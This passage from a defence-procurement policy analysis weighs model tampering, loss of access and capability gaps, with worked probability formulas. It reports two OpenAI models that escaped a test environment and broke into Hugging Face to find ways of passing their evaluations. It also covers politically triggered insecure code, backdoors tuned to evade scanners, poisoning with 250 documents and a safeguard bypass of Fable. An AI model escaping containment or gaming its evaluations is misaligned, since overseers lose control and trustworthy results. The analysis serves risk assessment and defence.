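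The security company CrowdStrike had found a similar effect half a year earlier. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, and repeated each combination five times. It ran the model from its weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the results. The share of answers with serious flaws rose from 19 per cent when no customer was named to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The 19 per cent baseline was not unusually high, since Lawfare gives 16 per cent for a Western open model in the same test.

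That rise amounts to about 68 flawed answers out of 250 instead of about 48. Among 121 descriptions, one or two gaps of that size could appear by chance. The result is more convincing because the topics with significant effects included Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, which Beijing treats as sensitive and which had nothing to do with the coding task. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line also taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected its code.

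In October 2026 the company Hirundo ran a stricter test on a small version of Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* that the company had the model build the same web service hundreds of times, changing only the named customer, and then attacked each app with ready-made exploits. The attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Asking for secure code didn't close the gap between American and neutral customers.

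Hirundo sells a modified version of the model as a fix. It chose the task because, of the 11 tasks in a smaller trial, that one showed the clearest gap. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a review by the anoni.net community, found no independent replication by 1 November. It also notes that Hirundo admits the study can't show whether anyone created the gap deliberately.

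Luria calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", which is more than either company claimed. A competent saboteur would probably not choose "Tibet" or "US federal agency" as a trigger, since those are among the first phrases a suspicious tester would try. The tests provide decent evidence that political training can damage a model's work for certain customers, but very little evidence about deliberate tampering.

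A ministry should care about the damage whatever the cause, and this kind is easy to measure. It can put its own name, unit titles and file headers into test prompts and compare the results with those from neutral prompts. It should also compare the model with the alternatives, because insecure code is common across models. In tests by Veracode (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced secure code in only 68 per cent of tasks, and two Chinese models beat several Western ones. If the ministry counts the flaws as lower performance, it shouldn't count them again as tampering risk.

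No one appears to have publicly confirmed a state-planted backdoor in a released model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warn in their November 2026 report that Chinese models' security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The report has a classified annex, so the American government may know more than it has published. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because practical scanners for language models are new and a state that had planted a backdoor would have strong reason to leave it unused until it mattered.

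### From a test result to a probability

A ministry can combine what it believed before testing with the result of the test. Let $p$ be the prior, the chance of tampering that it assigned beforehand. Let $d$ be the share of tampered models that the test catches, and $f$ the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If the model passes, the chance that it is tampered with anyway is

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

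At a prior of 5 per cent, 50 of 1,000 imaginary models are tampered with and 950 are clean. A test that catches 80 per cent of tampered models and never raises a false alarm removes 40, so 10 of the remaining 960 are tampered with, or about 1 per cent. If the test catches only 20 per cent, it removes 10 and leaves 40 tampered models among 990, or about 4 per cent, so a pass barely lowers the ministry's estimate of the risk. The table applies the same two tests to other priors, and all of its numbers are invented for illustration.

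| Chance before testing | After passing a test that catches 20% | After passing a test that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |

If a foreign model with a 5 per cent prior probability of tampering passes the strong test, its estimated risk falls to that of an untested domestic model with a 1 per cent prior. If the test is weak, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

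False alarms make a failed test weaker evidence of tampering but barely change the risk that remains after a pass. Suppose the strong test also flags 10 per cent of clean models. With a 5 per cent prior, a model that passes still has about a 1 per cent chance of having been tampered with. But out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 95 clean ones along with the 40 tampered ones, so a flagged model has only a 30 per cent chance of having been tampered with. A ministry that rejected every flagged model would mostly reject clean ones, so it would do better to investigate flagged models further.

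$d$ is the hardest number to estimate. Published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted, often with methods the scanner's designers knew about. A state could run the published scanners on its own backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passed. Suppose a scanner catches 80 per cent of ordinary backdoors and none of those designed to evade it, and the ministry thinks the two kinds are equally likely. Then $d$ is 40 per cent, and a pass lowers a 5 per cent prior to 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

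Running a second scanner helps only if it catches backdoors the first one misses. Two tests that each catch 80 per cent of backdoors, and miss independently of each other, would reduce the 5 per cent risk to about 0.2 per cent. If both look for memorised training examples, they will probably miss the same backdoors, and the risk will stay near the 1 per cent left after one test.

### Where the prior could come from

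There are no confirmed cases of hidden tampering, so a ministry has to base its prior estimate of the risk on reasoning about the people who could have tampered with the model.

An estimate of the risk can start with motive. A rival state has an obvious reason to want hidden influence over an opponent's forces. But it has less reason to tamper with a general model that millions of people download, including its own citizens and companies, than with a product it knows a particular military will buy. An ally's motive is usually weaker, though allies do spy on one another.

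The ministry should then ask whether the state can make the developer cooperate. Chinese rules on generative AI services require content to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike adds that providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found that these rules exempt work that doesn't serve the public in mainland China and contain no provision specifically on publishing weights. Because the rules govern content, an order to plant a backdoor would need another legal basis, most obviously China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. The party's authority over Chinese companies makes tampering possible but isn't evidence that anyone has used it for that purpose, though the House chairmen treat it as a reason for suspicion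 in itself.

The opportunity to tamper depends less on which country built the model, since insiders and poisoned web text threaten home-built models too. The finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model suggests that an attacker doesn't need a large budget. A home-built model therefore needs a prior probability of tampering above zero, even when the ministry trusts the company completely.

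The developer of a backdoored model also has to consider the consequences of discovery. If it releases the weights, it can never withdraw the evidence. A researcher in 2035 can run a better scanner on a file from 2026, and a company caught this way would probably lose its foreign customers. A hosted model is less risky for the attacker because the supplier can replace and delete the tampered version. Discovery also does the attacker little harm if the behaviour looks like an accident. Nobody can currently tell whether Qwen's weaker code was deliberate, and a state that wanted deniable sabotage might aim for something very similar.

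A ministry can combine these judgements into one probability by multiplying them, with each factor assuming that the earlier ones hold. Suppose it estimates a 30 per cent chance that a rival wants to tamper with this model despite the consequences of discovery, a 50 per cent chance that the rival gets somebody with access to do it, and a 30 per cent chance that the tampering survives training and affects the ministry's task. The product is 4.5 per cent, close to the prior used above. All three inputs are invented, and reasonable analysts could disagree about each.

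Halving every factor lowers the estimated risk to about 0.6 per cent, while factors of 60, 80 and 50 per cent raise it to 24 per cent. If the model passes the scanner that catches 20 per cent of tampered models, the range only falls to between 0.5 and 20 per cent. The ministry should therefore check whether it would choose the same model at both ends of the range.

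## Estimating the risk of losing access

The risk of losing access is easier to study than the risk of tampering because there are public cases to learn from. A ministry can lose a working model in five main ways.

The supplier's government can order it to stop serving foreigners. The supplier can object to what a customer is doing, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit. A model can stay available but refuse a particular request because its developer trained it to, or a filter on the supplier's servers can block the request. The supplier can replace the model with a version that does the ministry's task worse. The supplier can also run out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They expect that another company would probably buy a failing developer, and that prices and the pace of development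 could then change.

| What goes wrong | Who decides | Would a held copy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | The supplier's government | Yes, for the copy in hand |
| Supplier policy | The company's managers | Yes, unless the copy needs the vendor's staff or licence key |
| Refusal of a request | Whoever trained the model or set the filter | Partly: the server's filter is gone, but trained refusals remain |
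| Forced update | The company | Yes, because the ministry chooses when to update |
| Commercial failure | Lenders and investors | Yes, but nobody fixes or improves the model |

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

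According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic's less advanced models stayed available.

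A careful lawyer reviewing a ministry's contract in May would probably have rated the risk of losing access as low. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export in three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty applied to Anthropic. Buying the same model through two clouds would therefore not have protected a ministry.

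On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

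Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Fable came back with tighter guardrails, so a ministry that had tested it before the shutdown would have had to test it again.

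The shutdown overshadowed the G7 summit in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of advanced models but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models went on and off like a light switch, and he promised more money for French AI as insurance. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also explored how trusted partners could deploy the models in Europe.

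Commentators disagree about why Washington acted. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, a company President Trump had publicly attacked. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, argues that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool immediately available, and that Americans lost access to the models just as Europeans did. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

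None of these explanations depends on anything an ally did, so a ministry in Paris or Tokyo could have lost both models that evening even if it had excellent relations with Washington.

The order also covered only Anthropic's strongest models. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. This pattern comes from only a few weeks in one summer, but if it lasts, more capable models will carry a higher risk of withdrawal, and an allied model one generation older will be safer to depend on.

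### A domestic supplier and its own state

A state that buys from a domestic supplier doesn't have to worry about a foreign government's orders, but it can still get into a dispute with the supplier. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

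Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

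According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The government argues that a commander can't base plans on a tool whose maker may restrict it. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of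 a system on which missions depend.

Anthropic replies that AI isn't yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accuses the government of punishing it for its views. In its latest court filing, the company warns that any American firm could now be punished for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

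Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She called the government's record "slim" and blocked both the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he also thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing national-security work.

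The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and exclude it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists as still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

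At an earlier hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that it might behave unpredictably. Both points are fair, but they apply to every large model, including those of companies that accept "any lawful use". Whoever wins the case, these concerns give a ministry a better reason to test all models than to single out one supplier.

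Written limits also help the customer, who knows in advance what the supplier will object to and can buy something else for those tasks. Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit only after press reports and a review, when the unit already depended on its services. The supplier with the fewest written restrictions isn't necessarily the least likely to withdraw.

The 180-day deadline suggests that even the American military, which had several strong domestic alternatives, thought it might need up to half a year to remove a model from its systems. DoorDash estimated that replacing a single deeply embedded model would take about as long.

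### What Washington demands of its own vendors

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's letter, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires American security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no one "materially modif[ies]" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

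The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly violated this policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Under a separate instruction, agencies must bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, so that losing one would matter less.

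The rule concerns what a company is able to do, which is stricter than asking it to promise good behaviour. A company that hosts a model can always switch it off, whatever it has signed. Read literally, the rule therefore requires the government to hold the model's weights or at least control the machines it runs on. The phrase about contractual clauses suggests that officials will sometimes accept a promise instead.

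It is less clear how the rule applies to refusals. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it hasn't modified a system in use, but has arguably prevented a use. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, which he thinks Congress should decide.

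A dependent state could ask an American company for the same clause, and might get it. The state has much less leverage over the company than the Pentagon does, though foreign customers together bring in a growing share of the developers' revenue. The clause would partly protect the state from the company's own policies and updates. It would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the US government regardless of its foreign contracts.

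The state needs a promise from the US government to guard against an order cutting off its access. The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, but such a promise usually requires concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for closer access to American AI.

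They also doubt that allies would fully believe such a promise, and cite satellite navigation as an example. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. A promise would still be useful because it would oblige American officials to consider allies before acting, which they seem not to have done in June.

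### Refusal in the middle of an attack

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face needed help with an intrusion by two OpenAI models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information on how to pass their evaluations. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes what happened when Hugging Face turned to AI for its defence.

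To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face first tried leading American models hosted by their suppliers. It had to submit the attacker's real commands, the code that exploited its systems and traces of how the attacker controlled them. The suppliers' guardrails blocked this material because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The attacker, Hugging Face wrote, "was bound by no usage policy". The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, one of the six Chinese companies that American agencies later accused of distillation.

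The American models were available and probably capable enough, but their suppliers' rules made them useless for this task, even though nobody had singled out Hugging Face. This kind of loss is easy to miss when choosing a model, because a model with such restrictions will still answer the ministry's ordinary test questions. A cyber unit should test candidates on real malware and intrusion records, and an intelligence unit should test them on the violent or extremist material it reads.

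This is one incident, reported by the company that suffered it, Hugging Face, which didn't name the models that failed. A defence ministry could probably also arrange an exception in advance, because suppliers can relax their safeguards for a trusted customer. Woodward and Rogoyski mention that British and American government evaluators tested leading American models with the system-level safeguards switched off. But the ministry would still depend on the supplier's permission, and would need to get it before an attack began.

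Sherman concludes that policymakers shouldn't sort models into good and bad by country of origin. The case supports him, though origin can matter when the model's country has a stake in the attack being investigated. China had no stake in an attack by American software on an American company, so Hugging Face had little reason to fear that GLM would produce misleading results. If the intruder had been Chinese intelligence, a Chinese model would have been a much worse choice for the investigation, even if it didn't refuse to analyze the evidence.

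### What holding the weights protects

A ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using its current version through any of the five kinds of loss except refusals trained into the weights, which it can try to remove with further training. CEPA, a Washington research centre, argues that the June shutdown made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use.

That is true of a copy the ministry already has. The supply of new copies is less secure, because a government can restrict the sites that distribute them. Reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models led technology companies and start-up founders to protest. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state should store the weights of any model it may need, along with the computers to run them, and not count on downloading them later.

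A state can also lose access to the chips it needs to run a model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and later extended the controls to other places from which it feared chips might reach China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced caps on computing power for most countries, with preferential access for 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the plan before its main obligations took effect. A state that relies on a Chinese model to be independent of the United States may still need American chips to run it, and replacements when they wear out.

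A military that holds a model's weights has no right to the next version. Its copy keeps its abilities, but the opponent's models improve, and nobody is obliged to fix flaws discovered later. Access to future Chinese models depends on whether Beijing keeps allowing companies to release the weights of their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski report analysts' warnings that it might stop, for example if attackers used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to make only a few additions to the rules it published in 2023.

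These are warnings about what China could do. China's current rules don't address publishing weights, and it has a reason to leave them that way, because open models win foreign customers, especially when American supply looks erratic. A ministry should still assume that this could change with little notice, as American policy did in June, and ask how long its existing copy would remain good enough for the task.

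### The estimate for a given crisis

The historical record is a poor basis for estimating the risk. Legal commentators regarded the June order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. One such case in the four years since ChatGPT appeared gives a rate of one every four years. But if these orders come at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every 160 years to more than one a year.

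They probably don't come at random either. A supplier's government is most likely to interfere when it dislikes what the customer is doing, and a ministry cares most about losing a model during a war. So the estimate should be made separately for each crisis the ministry is preparing for. Let $q$ be the chance that the supplier's government wants the ministry's operation to stop or change. Let $w_1$ be the chance of losing the model if it does, and $w_0$ the chance of losing it anyway, through an accident of policy, a quarrel with the company or a bankruptcy. The withdrawal risk in that crisis is

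$$W = q\,w_1 + (1-q)\,w_0$$

Suppose a state uses a model hosted by an ally, with $w_1$ at 50 per cent and $w_0$ at 3 per cent. All numbers here are invented. In the first crisis, an enemy of both countries attacks the state, and the ministry puts $q$ at 5 per cent. In the second, the state fights a neighbour that the ally also supports, and the ministry puts $q$ at 60 per cent.

| Crisis | Chance that interests conflict ($q$) | Withdrawal risk ($W$) |
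|---|---|---|
| Attack by a common enemy | 5% | 5% |
| War with a neighbour the ally supports | 60% | 31% |

If the first crisis is nine times as likely as the second, the average risk is 8 per cent, which overstates the risk in the first and greatly understates it in the second. The causes also differ. In the first crisis, slightly more than half of the risk comes from $w_0$, which covers events like the June shutdown. These may be over in weeks, and a modest fallback model might be enough until then. In the second crisis, nearly all of the risk comes from a deliberate decision by the ally, and the model could stay unavailable for as long as the war lasts.

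The alliance as a whole is therefore a poor guide to $q$. Britain and the United States fought together in Korea until 1953, but three years later the United States used financial pressure to force Britain out of Suez. For each crisis, the ministry has to ask whether the two governments would want the same outcome, and whether they would still agree if the war went badly or civilian casualties mounted. With a domestic supplier, it has to ask the same questions about the company's managers and engineers.

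For an open-weight model from a rival's company, the formula gives a near-zero risk of losing the stored copy in a war with that rival, even though $q$ is close to 100 per cent, because nobody can recall the file. However, a backdoor in that file would be most valuable to the rival during such a war.

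## Measuring the capability given up

A ministry that rejects the stronger model because of these risks has to accept worse performance. The gap depends on the task, and published estimates of it for the same model can differ by months.

Evaluators describe a capability gap in three ways. They can say how long ago the best models performed as well as the weaker model does now, give both models' success rates on the same task, or estimate the longest task each model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

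A commander should care most about the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of intercepts contains 1,000 important messages, and that the stronger model catches 95 per cent of them and the trusted model 90 per cent. Choosing the trusted model then means missing 100 important messages instead of 50. The commander couldn't work that out from being told that the trusted model is "five months behind". The lag in months is more useful to a procurement official who wants to know how soon a trusted model will reach today's standard, and task length helps a unit decide how much work to hand over without supervision.

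### How far behind DeepSeek was

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported in May that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed leading American models by about eight months. CAISI had run nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

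$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

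DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work, because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek chose which ones to report. CAISI also used some private tests, which a developer can't train for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

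CAISI's method has weaknesses. It gave the five fields equal weight, although a military buyer may have no use for abstract puzzles. It estimated DeepSeek's score on the main cyber test from a subset of the tasks. It also gave the models equal budgets in tokens, which puts a cheap model at a disadvantage if the buyer's limit is money. Outsiders can't check the private tests, which matters because CAISI is an American agency grading a Chinese competitor.

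Any single figure hides big differences between tasks, which is the larger problem for a ministry. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the Chinese open-weight model about level overall with an American model released six months earlier. The table compares some of GLM-5.2's scores with those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
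|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Fixing bugs in public software projects | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Hacking challenges | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21% | 41% | 57% |

A ministry would lose little by using GLM-5.2 to answer written science questions, but it would lose almost half of the stronger models' performance by using it to rewrite old software. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test but by 36 on the private one, perhaps partly because developers train for well-known public tests.

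### Cyber operations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than seven months behind on long attacks, because it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and hadn't been a leader in cyber even when new.

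UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The cause matters to a buyer because better software around the model might help with planning but would do little to make up for missing skill.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. On 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running its own code on the target. The leading models achieved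 it 20 times on average.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent and attempts were independent, Kimi K3 would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, about the same as one of the strongest models has in a single try. Retrying can therefore make up for a weaker model when attempts are cheap and success is easy to recognise, as when a defender searches its own code for flaws. DeepSeek's low price makes it especially suited to this. UK AISI estimates that a full run of the network attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Retrying works much less well for an attacker whose first failure alerts the target, and The Last Ones does not test this because it has no defenders.

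The American models also ran without the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers get. Hugging Face's experience in July showed how much those safeguards can matter, so a ministry should compare the versions it would receive.

The test should also use enough tasks to distinguish the models reliably. Telling a 70 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one takes about 360 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same ones.

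### The newest models

In August 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and so has an interest in open ones being seen as dangerous. The gap Barry measures in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is larger than the House chairmen imply when they say America's six-month lead no longer holds in cyber.

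The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined, GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training. It could compare the altered code with the original, which it couldn't do with a ministry's secret software. Closed models also use remembered code, so the test may overstate how well both kinds of model would perform on military code.

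GLM-5.3 does better in ordinary programming. KrASIA reports that it ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of difficult software projects.

The most recent overall comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is dated 3 December. It takes each open-weight model's score on one index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 177. This is the most useful comparison available for a state that wants to hold the weights, because it suggests that choosing an American model over a Chinese one means giving up about three months of progress.

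The capability given up also varies by task. When CAISI compared open models in late 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss solved 50 per cent of one set of hacking challenges and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent, but Kimi was well ahead at fixing software bugs.

The lag in months also depends on the index and the date. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports a lag of about a month and a half on an index weighted towards everyday coding and agent tasks, and about five months on one that adjusts for the difficulty of each test. Even on one index, the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

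scaling01 also distinguishes how old the laggard's current level is from how long it will take to reach the leader's current level. For Kimi K3 the first figure was about five months. The second, for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview overall, was a forecast of roughly nine to eleven months from that model's release. A ministry planning to wait for a trusted model to catch up needs the second figure.

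European, Korean, Japanese and Indian models are mostly missing from these comparisons. CAISI's charts cover only American and Chinese models, and scaling01 leaves Europe out on the grounds that it hasn't seriously tried to compete. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on Raschka's index, any open-weight model from these places was at least 93 days behind on 3 December, and possibly much further. Some of these models have other advantages. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's training data and code along with the weights, which makes the model's origin unusually easy to check.

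South Korea's target of 95 per cent of the leading models' performance is hard to interpret without a named test. GLM-5.2 already meets the target in competition mathematics. On Raschka's index, where the leader scored 368, a model would need about 350 to meet it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

### From months to task length

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the leader's horizon doubles every $D$ months and another model is $L$ months behind, then

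$$\frac{\text{leader's horizon}}{\text{other model's horizon}} = 2^{L/D}$$

With $D = 3.6$, the weaker model's tasks are about 2.2 times shorter if it lags by four months and about 4.7 times shorter if it lags by eight. If the leading model can complete 24-hour tasks half the time, a model four months behind can complete tasks of about 11 hours with the same success rate, and one eight months behind can complete tasks of about 5 hours.

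The calculation assumes that the leader has improved steadily and that a lag measured on general tests also applies to the specific task. The ratio stays constant only if both models improve at the same rate. The ratio is very sensitive to the doubling time $D$. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a doubling time of eight months for performance in some areas, and at that rate an eight-month lag only halves the task length. Mozilla calculates a ratio of 1.74 for a lag of 4.4 months, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months.

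Completing a task half the time is rarely good enough for a commander, so the horizons have to be converted back into success rates. One simple way is to assume that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. This rule and the leading model's 24-hour horizon are both invented for illustration, and together they give the following rates.

| Length of task | Leader | Four months behind | Eight months behind |
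|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 75% | 58% | 39% |
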